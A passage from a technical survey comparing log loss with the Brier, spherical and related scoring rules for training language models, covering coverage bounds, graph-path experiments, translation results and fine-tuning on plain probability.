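To see why, let $r = q/p$. The KL divergence equals the average of $r\ln r - r + 1$ over responses drawn from the model. This expression is never negative, and it is at least $r(\ln N - 1)$ wherever $r \ge N$. Responses in that region contribute exactly $\text{Cov}_N$ to the average of $r$, so KL is at least $\text{Cov}_N(\ln N - 1)$.

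The trouble is that the KL divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences of its tokens. With a modest 0.01 per token and $N = 1{,}000$, the bound quickly becomes useless:

| Length in tokens | KL | Upper bound on Cov₁₀₀₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 17% |
| 500 | 5 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 169% |

Getting the bound down to 5% for texts of 500 tokens would take about $10^{44}$ attempts.

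Whether coverage is actually that bad depends on how the divergence is distributed across texts. If the model puts 1% of its probability on invalid tokens at every step, it gives every valid 500-token text $0.99^{500}$, or 1/152, of its true probability. Cov₁₀₀ is then 100%, and Cov₂₀₀ is zero. But a KL of 5 could also come from 5% of texts having a log ratio of 100 each, while the model gets the other texts right. The coverage profile is then 5%, whether the model gets a hundred attempts or a billion.

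### A rare side that never comes up

A model can have infinite KL divergence and still cover 99.9% of outcomes. Suppose a coin lands on its rare side with probability 0.001, and we fit a model to 500 flips by minimizing log loss, which matches the observed frequency. With probability $0.999^{500}$, or about 0.61, the rare side never appears, so the model gives it zero probability and has infinite KL divergence. Yet for every $N$, the model fails to cover only the rare side, which makes up 0.1% of outcomes. If the rare side does appear, its fitted probability is at least 0.002, and the model covers everything.

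More flips don't make the average KL divergence finite. After 10,000 flips, the chance of having missed the rare side is only about one in 22,000, but the KL is infinite in that case, so the average is infinite too. Selten criticized log loss for this infinite penalty on a forecaster who calls an improbable event impossible. The coverage profile penalizes the same error in proportion to the event's probability.

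Chen and colleagues' main theorem extends this from coins to models of text. Let $\mathcal{N}(\alpha)$ be the number of models one needs on a list so that every model in the class agrees with some model on the list to within $\alpha$ in all its log probabilities. Then, with $n$ training examples, the model with the lowest log loss satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and up to constant factors,

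$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\ln N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon > 0}\left\{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\right\} + \frac{\ln \mathcal{N}(c \ln N) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

for $N \ge 8$ and a small constant $c$. The part in braces is a standard rate for this kind of estimation, and dividing by $\ln N$ makes severe neglect rarer than mild neglect. The remaining part allows for outcomes missing from the sample, as with the coin, and distinguishes only between models whose probabilities differ by large factors.

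This bound doesn't depend explicitly on text length, although length can enter through $\mathcal{N}$. The best comparable guarantee for KL divergence has an extra factor, the logarithm of the largest possible ratio $q/p$, which can grow in proportion to length. Chen and colleagues describe this difference by saying that coverage generalises faster than log loss, meaning that the same training data can give good coverage while the log loss on new texts is still far from its optimum.

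This follows from the logarithm. Suppose a model gives 2% of texts one thousandth of their true probability. Its loss is 6.9 higher than the true distribution's on each of those texts, or 0.138 higher per text on average. It can offset some of this by giving the other 98% more than their true probability, but probabilities sum to one, so that lowers the expected loss by at most 0.02 per text. The model could score better than the true distribution only by chance in the training sample, which becomes very unlikely with enough texts. If the model were off by a factor of a million, its extra loss on each of the 2% would double, so log loss would rule it out with fewer texts. Under a bounded score such as the Brier score, the larger error would add almost nothing to the loss.

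### Paths through layered graphs

Chen and colleagues tested the difference between KL and coverage on a puzzle where they knew the true distribution. Each prompt lists the connections of a graph with a start, a target and eight layers of four nodes between them. The answer is a path from start to target, written as a sequence of node numbers. Six of the layers have one node that leads onward, and the other two each have two, one even-numbered and one odd-numbered. The remaining nodes are dead ends, so there are four valid paths.

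In the training answers, the path for 90% of graphs takes the node in each layer whose parity (even or odd) matches the layer's number, and the path for the other 10% takes the opposite node. A feature of the prompt determines which of these two rules applies, but computing that feature requires picking out a particular half of the graph's nodes, which was too hard for the network to learn during this training.

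A network that can't tell the two kinds of graph apart has to divide its probability between the two rules' paths. These are the consequences of three possible divisions:

| Common rule / rare rule | KL | Cov₈ | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.325 | 10% | 96.5% | 100% |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.470 | 10% | 91.0% | 96.3% |

The even split has the best Pass@N but the worst KL divergence, so it has a worse log loss than the overconfident split in the last row. The 0.9 to 0.1 split has the best log loss, and would also do best under any other strictly proper scoring rule, because those are the true frequencies given the information available to the network.

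In the experiment, small GPT-2-style networks trained first on an equal mixture of both rules and a third kind of graph with randomly chosen valid paths, and then on the 90/10 mixture. KL divergence improved throughout the second stage. The coverage profile improved at first, was best when the network did about equally well on both rules, and then worsened as performance on the rare rule fell and performance on the common one improved. Every batch in that stage contained new graphs, so memorising the training set didn't cause the decline. Across checkpoints, KL and coverage predicted Pass@N about equally well for small N, and coverage predicted it better for large N.

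Another experiment used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 middle layers. Most graphs were easy, but 5% had forks in half of their layers and a rule too hard to learn. KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to path length, while the coverage profile stayed the same. A network that guessed at every fork would produce this result. On the hard graphs, it would give the right path a probability of 1/16, 1/256 or 1/4,096, depending on length, so the log ratio would grow steadily while the share of neglected paths stayed at 5%.

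### Choosing a checkpoint for coverage

The theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution and that training finds the model with the lowest log loss. Chen and colleagues also assume that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and later training, and that training texts split neatly into prompts and responses. In the 90/10 experiment, the network couldn't learn which rule applied, which breaks the first assumption in practice, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

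When no model in the class matches the true distribution, the one with the lowest log loss can be the wrong choice for repeated sampling. Suppose an answer has a true probability of 0.5 on every prompt. Model A gives it 0.2 on 99% of prompts and the correct 0.5 on the rest. Model B gives it the correct 0.5 on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest. The KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.22 for A and 0.06 for B, so B has the lower log loss, even though A gives every answer at least 40% of its true probability.

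Chen and colleagues propose choosing between such models by a tournament. A checkpoint loses to a rival on a held-out text if the rival gives that text at least $N$ times as much probability. The tournament selects the checkpoint whose highest loss rate against any single rival is lowest. With $N = 100$, the model with the enormous error loses to its rival on 0.5% of texts and never wins, so the tournament selects the rival. The method doesn't require knowing the true distribution, and its guarantee holds even if every candidate is wrong. In the graph experiment, it selected checkpoints with better Pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

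They also propose a change to the optimiser. Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the tokens in a text. For some prompts the sum grows with length, which forces the learning rate down, and for others it is small, so that learning becomes very slow. Dividing the batch's gradient $g$ by its own size limits every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\lambda + \lVert g \rVert}$$

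Here $g$ points toward higher likelihood, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With large enough batches, the coverage guarantee no longer depends on text length. The proof covers only models that apply a softmax to fixed features, whereas a neural network learns its features. Chen and colleagues speculate that Adam may have a similar advantage because it also rescales gradients. There is reason for caution, because Kar's calculation shows that the same rescaling makes Adam underestimate very rare tokens.

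### Diversity or precision

If repeated sampling needs some probability on every good answer, one might expect a more spread-out model to be a better start for reinforcement learning. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, tested this by changing the pretraining loss itself. Their objective multiplies the log-loss gradient for the observed token $y$ by

$$p_y^{\,1 - (1 - p_y)^{\beta}}$$

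With $\beta = 0$ this weight is 1, giving ordinary log loss. With $\beta = -0.25$, the "precision" setting, it rises to at most 1.14, for tokens with a probability near one half. With $\beta = 0.5$, the "diversity" setting, it falls as low as 0.81. The modified loss is still local, so by the theorem on local scores it can't be proper. If one word has a true probability of 0.5 and 500 others share the rest equally, the forecast with the lowest expected loss gives that word 0.53 under the precision setting and 0.45 under the diversity setting.

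For a token with probability one in a thousand, both weights are within half a per cent of 1. Unlike some bounded fine-tuning losses, neither setting therefore removes the strong push that log loss gives to surprising tokens. Wu and colleagues also tried treating the tail separately by adding a small penalty on every wrong token outside the model's 100 most likely ones.

They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens, continued on 100 billion more with a larger share of reasoning material, and then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 10- and 20-billion-parameter models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they are not directly comparable with the 4-billion one. All settings reached similar log losses in pretraining, but their entropies differed as intended. The table gives the average accuracy of single answers, followed by Pass@64, over six mathematics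 benchmarks after reinforcement learning:

| Parameters | Log loss | Precision | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 20.5 / 51.0 | 21.3 / 50.4 | 21.4 / 50.1 |
| 10 billion | 14.4 / 47.5 | 16.2 / 50.8 | 14.5 / 49.6 |
| 20 billion | 34.8 / 65.6 | 36.1 / 67.5 | 32.4 / 68.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that precision gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. Single-answer accuracy supports this conclusion. The precision setting beat log loss at all three model sizes, by 0.9 to 1.8 points, while the diversity setting matched log loss at one size and did clearly worse at another. Pass@64 supports the conclusion less clearly, since diversity was slightly ahead of precision in the largest model and log loss was best in the smallest. Scores often move by a point or two between checkpoints 100 steps apart, so most of these gaps are weak evidence.

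The diversity setting started reinforcement learning with extra entropy, but its entropy collapsed early and its answers became much shorter. Before reinforcement learning, the precision setting already had the best Pass@64 on mathematics in the largest model, with 66.8 against 64.8 for diversity and 63.1 for log loss. In the 10-billion-parameter model, the three settings were within a point of each other.

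The penalty on the tail beat log loss on both measures in the 4- and 10-billion-parameter models, scoring 21.3 / 51.2 and 16.5 / 49.9 respectively. The coverage profile may explain why. A little probability wasted at every token adds up to a large shortfall for every long answer, as in the 500-token example. Suppressing invalid tokens can therefore improve coverage, whereas losing a whole kind of answer, as the graph networks did, hurts repeated sampling. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the coverage profile, so this is only a plausible reading of their results.

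### Laboratories still track the loss

Despite this, AI developers still rely on pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average log loss per token, so the two always rank models the same way.

OpenAI measured the log loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

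Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development, and he stresses that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

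Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much that omission matters for open-weight models. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), probably mainly because of better post-training. The estimate may not apply to the leading closed models, especially if a cap on perplexity led developers to put all their effort into post-training.

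## Language models trained on the Brier and spherical scores

Nearly all the language models in the last two sections were trained on log loss or a close variant. In 2024, Shao and colleagues trained text generators on two bounded scoring rules, the Brier and spherical scores, applied token by token. They believed they were the first to train text generators on a scoring rule other than log loss.

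### How hard each score pushes

All three scores have their minimum at the true distribution, but they differ in how strongly they correct a forecast that is far from it. Raising the logit $z_y$ of the correct token changes every probability, because softmax makes them sum to one:

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_y} = p_j\left(\mathbf{1}\{j = y\} - p_y\right)$$

The Brier loss changes with each probability at the rate $2(p_j - \mathbf{1}\{j = y\})$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the vocabulary gives

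$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{Brier}}}{\partial z_y} = -2p_y\left(1 - 2p_y + \sum_j p_j^2\right) = -2p_y\, L_{\text{Brier}}$$

The expression in brackets is the Brier loss, which is at most 2, so the upward push on the correct token is at most $4p_y$ and vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero. For log loss, the push is $1 - p_y$, which approaches 1 in the same limit. The spherical score's push is $s(1 - s^2)$, where $s$ is $p_y$ divided by the length of the forecast vector, so this push also vanishes as $p_y$ approaches zero.

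The table gives the push on the correct token when the model puts the rest of its probability on a single wrong one:

| Probability of the correct token | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.354 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.324 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| one in a million | 1.0 | 0.000004 | 0.000001 |

A model trained on the Brier score can get stuck with a wrong forecast. Suppose a token comes next 1% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million and gives the rest to one other token. Averaged over outcomes, the gradient pushing up the rarer token's logit is 0.01 under log loss and 0.00000004 under the Brier score. Both scores have the same optimum, but in practice the model would reach it only with log loss.

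### Training from scratch

An untrained model gives every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is then nearly 1 under log loss, 0.0056 under the spherical score and 0.00006 under the Brier score.

The results follow the same order. Shao and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch to translate English into German and French and to summarise news articles. On all three datasets, models trained with log loss learned fastest and had the best final results, those trained with the spherical score came second, and those trained with the Brier score were slowest and worst.

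Shao and colleagues suggest that log loss's larger early gradients may explain this. The smaller gradients of the other two scores are less of a disadvantage than their raw size implies, because optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients that are small throughout. But rescaling doesn't restore the balance between tokens, so tokens to which the model already gives high probability still dominate the update. Shao and colleagues also point out that they took their learning rates and other settings from earlier work with log loss, so the Brier and spherical scores might do better with settings tuned for them.

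### Switching after log loss

A model already trained on log loss gives most correct tokens a reasonable probability, so it matters less that the Brier and spherical scores give weak gradients when that probability is very low. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a model partway on log loss, then switched to another score for the remaining steps without changing the total number of steps. For English–German, they used the new score for the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps.

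They also tried the two scores on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had gone through ordinary pretraining. Here they changed the loss only during instruction tuning, on 52,000 examples. The table gives BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one (higher is better):

| Model and task | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, English–German | 27.61 | 28.01 | 28.07 |
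| Transformer, English–French | 41.92 | 42.50 | 42.09 |
| LLaMA-7B, English–German | 25.42 | 29.15 | 29.07 |
| LLaMA-7B, Chinese–English | 13.17 | 17.75 | 17.95 |
| LLaMA-13B, English–German | 29.35 | 29.54 | 29.82 |
| LLaMA-13B, Chinese–English | 16.27 | 19.99 | 19.59 |

The small Transformers improved modestly. For LLaMA-7B, the Brier score raised the average over four translation tasks by 3.3 points, to the level of a log-loss model almost twice its size. With the Brier score, that larger model gained 1.6 points on average but hardly improved on English-to-German translation. LLaMA-7B's summaries also improved.

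On MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions with follow-ups, the models tuned on the Brier and spherical scores did better overall than the log-loss model, especially at reasoning and extracting information. The log-loss model was better at writing, role play and questions about science and technology. Writing and role play tasks have many good answers, so a loss that neglects unlikely words might well hurt performance on them, but this explanation fits the science and technology questions less well.

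Shao and colleagues also tested the $\alpha$-power scores, a family that includes the Brier score:

$$(\alpha - 1)\sum_j p_j^{\alpha} - \alpha\, p_y^{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

At $\alpha = 2$ this is the Brier score, apart from a constant. Near $\alpha = 1$, after rescaling, it approaches log loss. Between the two, the push on an unlikely correct token shrinks roughly as $p_y^{\alpha-1}$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, a correct token with a probability of one in a million gets a push of about 0.00075, almost 200 times what it gets under the Brier score. Translation quality was best around $\alpha = 2$, stayed competitive at lower values and usually fell noticeably at higher ones. A similar extension of the spherical score showed the same pattern.

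### A smoothing target that costs nothing to ignore

Many translation models train with label smoothing, which keeps them from becoming overconfident and helps most when data is scarce. With 100 labels and 10% smoothing, the smoothed target assigns a probability of 0.901 to the correct label and 0.001 to each of the others.

Shao and colleagues extended the idea to any score $S$ by mixing the loss for the correct label with the average loss over all $m$ labels:

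$$S^{\varepsilon}(p, y) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,S(p, y) + \frac{\varepsilon}{m}\sum_j S(p, j)$$

If $S$ is strictly proper, the best forecast is exactly the blurred target. But a bounded score charges very little for ignoring the blur. These are the expected losses in the example with 100 labels:

| Forecast | Log loss | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred target | 0.778 | 0.188 | −0.9011 |
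| All probability on the correct label | infinite | 0.198 | −0.9010 |

A softmax never gives a label exactly zero probability, but even with a millionth on each wrong label, the log loss is 1.37. The spherical score is nearly the same for the two forecasts, so training on it does almost nothing to preserve the model's small probabilities.

On ten small translation datasets of talks, switching an unsmoothed model to the plain Brier score raised its average BLEU from 32.81 to 33.44, but switching a model first trained with label smoothing lowered it from 33.91 to 33.63. The plain spherical score lowered the label-smoothed model's average slightly, to 33.86. Adding smoothing to the two scores hardly helped, giving 33.80 for Brier and 33.89 for spherical.

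Shao and colleagues got better results by bringing back some log loss. They added a logarithmic penalty on every label whose probability was below its smoothing target, which leaves the score strictly proper. The averages rose to 34.49 and 34.43, the highest of all.

### Better translations, worse log loss

To check whether the bounded scores taught the models a better distribution over translations, Shao and colleagues tracked several scores on the English–German test set during the switch. With either new score, BLEU, the Brier score and the spherical score all improved, while log loss became significantly worse. The models had moved closer to the true distribution in squared distance but further from it in KL divergence.

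The test method hides much of what got worse. The translations came from beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step and returns the one with the highest total log probability. It never samples from the tail. Suppose "car" is the right next word half the time, "vehicle" 40% of the time, and each of 100 rarer words 0.1% of the time:

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
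|---|---|---|
| "car" | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| "vehicle" | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Each rarer word | 0.001 | one in a million |
| Excess log loss | 0.008 | 0.596 |
| Excess Brier | 0.0072 | 0.0051 |
| Most probable word | "vehicle" | "car" |

Forecast B gives almost no probability to a tenth of the valid continuations, and its log loss is far worse. But its Brier score is better, and the word it ranks highest is also better.

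Sharp forecasts also help beam search by reducing its bias towards short translations. Every extra word lowers a translation's total log probability, and the English–German test did not correct for length. When the likely words have probabilities close to 1, each extra word lowers the total only slightly, so the bias shrinks.

Shao and colleagues think that switching scores may help a model escape a region where training has stalled. Their comparison with other losses suggests that sharper forecasts alone may be enough to produce the gain. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap for summaries, an improper loss designed to make forecasts sharper than the data reached 40.15, compared with 40.20 for both the Brier and spherical scores and 39.72 for log loss.

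Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, gives an identity that separates accuracy from sharpness when a question has one correct answer. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$, the chance that a single sampled answer is the correct answer $y$ is

$$p_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - L_{\text{Brier}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a^2$$

The last sum is the chance that two samples agree, whether or not they are right. Single-answer accuracy is the linear score that rewarded exaggeration in the rain example. Claiming certainty there raises the expected linear score from 0.58 to 0.70 but worsens the expected Brier loss from 0.42 to 0.60. The second term therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate.

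Fan found signs of this in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. After 150 steps, a small Qwen model's single-answer accuracy had risen from 51.5% to 55.7%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts was still 83.6%. Fan proposes training mainly on the Brier part and adding the sharpening part near the end. This idea has so far been tested in simulations.

### When the scores agree

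Shao and colleagues also asked whether their scores could help to evaluate language models. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) introduces such a measure, BrierLM, for models that can generate text but can't state its probability. It needs two samples $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the model. Averaged over many samples,

$$\mathbf{1}\{x_1 = y\} + \mathbf{1}\{x_2 = y\} - \mathbf{1}\{x_1 = x_2\}$$

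equals $2p_y - \sum_j p_j^2$, which is one minus the Brier loss. Across ordinary language models and training checkpoints, BrierLM had a correlation of −0.966 with log loss. The sign is negative because BrierLM is higher for better models.

Almost all metrics improve together as an ordinary model learns, so even a correlation this high doesn't make the Brier score and log loss interchangeable as training objectives. In the translation experiment, the two diverged as soon as training targeted one of them.

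The scores differ less when a model states a probability in words. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B by reinforcement learning to answer yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the score that served as the reward. On 965 new questions, with the one-term version of the Brier score:

| Reward | Log loss | Brier | Calibration error |
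|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 |

Training on log loss gave the best log loss, and training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, both by small margins. Each main result comes from a single training run. The gradient doesn't vanish in the same way here, because the score is computed from a number the model writes, not from its token probabilities. The researchers also limited the stated probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the log loss on one question couldn't exceed about 6.9.

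### Brier scoring in a language flow

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) tests the Brier score on continuous language flows, which generate text at all positions together instead of from left to right. A flow starts with a random vector at each position and moves these vectors in small steps toward embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens. At each step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position, averages the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities, and moves the position's vector toward that average.

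One way to train such a model is to minimise the squared distance between this average and the correct token's embedding. But different forecasts can have the same average, just as a forecast split between the digits 0 and 8 averages 4. Jiang and colleagues apply the Brier score to the probabilities themselves, which removes the ambiguity. They prove that a small squared error in the probabilities guarantees a small error in each step. (Log loss gives a similar guarantee, through Pinsker's inequality, so the proof alone is no reason to prefer the Brier score.)

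Jiang and colleagues took models trained on log loss and trained them further with each objective for about 614 million tokens, keeping the embeddings fixed. They did this for web pages (OpenWebText) and news sentences (LM1B). Generative perplexity is GPT-2's perplexity on the generated text, so it is low when the text is predictable. The perplexity on human text is an upper bound because the exact value is hard to compute.

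| | Log loss | Squared distance | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web: generative perplexity | 53.6 | 43.7 | 34.9 |
| Web: perplexity on human text | 38.4 | 40.4 | 41.6 |
| Web: repeated four-token sequences | 5.1% | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| News: generative perplexity | 89.9 | 83.6 | 80.1 |
| News: perplexity on human text | 46.4 | 54.4 | 55.5 |
| News: repeated four-token sequences | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.18% |

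As in translation, the generated text scored better, but the likelihood bound on human text got worse. On a second estimate, which isn't a bound on the likelihood, the Brier model did better than the log-loss model on web pages and worse on news. The log-loss runs also weighted the noise levels differently, so the loss wasn't the only difference between the runs.

Jiang and colleagues ran every model at several temperatures, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of sharpness. At a temperature of 0.9, the log-loss model's generative perplexity on web pages fell to 26.9, with 9.4% repetition. Both figures are lower than the Brier model's at a temperature of 1, but the log-loss model's choice of tokens was also less varied. If we interpolate between temperatures to match the Brier model's token entropy, the log-loss model's perplexity is roughly 38 to 40 on web pages, against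 35 for the Brier model, and about 82 on news, against 80. Most of the Brier score's advantage could therefore come from sharper forecasts, which can also be produced by lowering the temperature slightly, without retraining.

### Plain sampling and perturbed text

If sharpness explains much of the gain, the Brier score should look worse when models sample directly from their forecasts. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Brier score with log loss under this kind of sampling, using three models trained on a small set of Wikipedia articles. The models continued texts from four sources. On MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human text, the Brier score did worse than log loss in eight of the twelve comparisons, better in two and equally well in two. Many of the gaps are within the margin of error, but the smallest model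 did clearly worse with the Brier score on Wikipedia text.

Their own method inserts synonyms of earlier words at random places before the model predicts the next token, both in training and when generating. They describe the whole family of power scores as possible objectives for it, but ran only the Brier case. The table gives MAUVE on Wikipedia text, followed by web text:

| Model | Log loss | Brier | Log loss, perturbed | Brier, perturbed |
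|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.83 / 0.44 | 0.71 / 0.40 | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.89 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.58 | 0.91 / 0.65 |

With perturbation, the Brier score beat log loss in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The inserted synonyms vary from one draw to the next, so the model's overall forecast is an average over many slightly different contexts. Averaging flattens a forecast, which may help a model that starts out too sharp. Lowering the temperature of the perturbed log-loss models could test this guess.

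## Fine-tuning on probability instead of log probability

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on prompts paired with good answers, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions. The usual loss is log loss on the answer's tokens. Since 2025, several groups have tried maximising the probability of each correct token instead of its logarithm. This objective is even simpler than the Brier score.

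Log loss and plain probability belong to one family of losses. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$f_a(p) = \frac{1 - p^a}{a}$$

At $a = 1$ the loss is $1 - p$, so minimising it means maximising $p$ itself. As $a$ approaches 0, $p^a = e^{a \ln p}$ gets close to $1 + a \ln p$, so the loss approaches $-\ln p$.

### Which tokens get the strongest push

Raising the correct token's logit raises $p$ at the rate $p(1 - p)$, and the loss falls by $p^{a-1}$ per unit of $p$. The upward push on the logit is the product of the two:

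$$p^a (1 - p)$$

This is the push from log loss, $1 - p$, multiplied by $p^a$. The downward pushes on all the other tokens shrink by the same factor, so $a$ determines how much each position in the text counts.

| Probability of the correct token | Log loss | $a = 0.1$ | Plain probability | $a = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.09 | almost 0 |
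| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.0099 | almost 0 |
| one in a million | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.000001 | almost 0 |

The push is strongest at $p = a/(1 + a)$. This is 0.91 for $a = 10$, 0.5 for plain probability, and close to zero for log loss.

### The Brier score with a term missing

The Brier score is $1 - 2p_y + \sum_j p_j^2$. Removing the sum, which is the non-local part, leaves $1 - 2p_y$. Apart from constants, this is plain probability, the same linear score that rewarded the rain forecaster for exaggerating.

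Suppose a solution can continue in two ways, with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that predicts these probabilities assigns the actual next token an average probability of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A model that assigns probability 1 to the first option averages 0.6, so the loss rewards dropping the second.

Training would even move a model away from the correct forecast. Averaged over outcomes, the push on option $k$'s logit under plain probability is

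$$p_k \left( q_k - \sum_j q_j p_j \right)$$

where $q$ is the true distribution. At the honest forecast the first option's logit gets an upward push of $0.6 \times (0.6 - 0.52) = 0.048$, and the second's gets an equal push downward.

For $a$ between 0 and 1, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is proportional to $q_k^{1/(1-a)}$, which is the true distribution at a temperature of $1 - a$. In the example, the best forecast is 0.69 and 0.31 with $a = 0.5$, and 0.98 and 0.02 with $a = 0.9$. Plain probability corresponds to $a = 1$, a temperature of zero, where the best forecast puts all the probability on the most likely token. This is harmless when only one token can be right, but a worked solution can usually begin in many ways.

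### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at plain probability from reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Fine-tuning can be written in the same form, with a reward only for answers that match the reference exactly. Because the model samples the reference with probability $p$, each match has to be weighted by $1/p$. They regard this weight as a badly designed reward that makes updates unstable when $p$ is small.

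Their method, dynamic fine-tuning, cancels the factor by multiplying each token's log loss by $p$ and treating that multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Since the gradient of $\ln p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, the result is

$$-p\,\nabla \ln p = -\nabla p$$

This is the gradient of plain probability. The instability argument is weaker than it looks, because the gradient of log loss with respect to a logit never exceeds 1 in absolute value.

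Wu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after fine-tuning with log loss and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. Weighting each solution by the probability of the whole text left the score almost unchanged at 15.8%, because a 400-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a weight of only about $5 \times 10^{-19}$.

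Questions about facts gave the opposite result. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, log loss raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. A model usually gives low probability to a token that states a fact it doesn't know, and the new loss has almost no gradient on such tokens.

Dynamic fine-tuning also pushed token probabilities on the training text toward 0 and 1. The least probable tokens were largely punctuation and words like "the" and "let". Wu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may benefit from not fitting such tokens closely. Another explanation is that the loss is improper. Several connecting words often fit equally well, and the loss rewards a model for settling on one of them.

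### Mathematics, medicine and puzzles

The broadest comparison comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, who used 8 base models, 27 benchmarks and 7 domains. For mathematics, they fine-tuned four models on 67,000 worked solutions. They also tried a version of log loss that skips every token to which the model gives a probability below 0.2. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, in per cent:

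| Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Log loss above 0.2 only | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

Skipping unlikely tokens achieved nearly all of the gain, and slightly exceeded it in the largest Qwen model. Log loss therefore did harm on this task mainly by pushing up the probability of those tokens.

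In medicine, where the models trained on 23,000 examples, the two losses gave similar results. Log loss did clearly better on puzzles where the model must identify a word drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Li and colleagues believe that such puzzles are absent from the models' pretraining data.

| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | Log loss | Plain probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
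| Medicine | LLaMA 3B | 19.48 | 37.99 | 36.29 |
| Medicine | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.59 | 35.13 | 35.02 |
| Medicine | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Puzzles | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.34 | 0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.20 | 0 |

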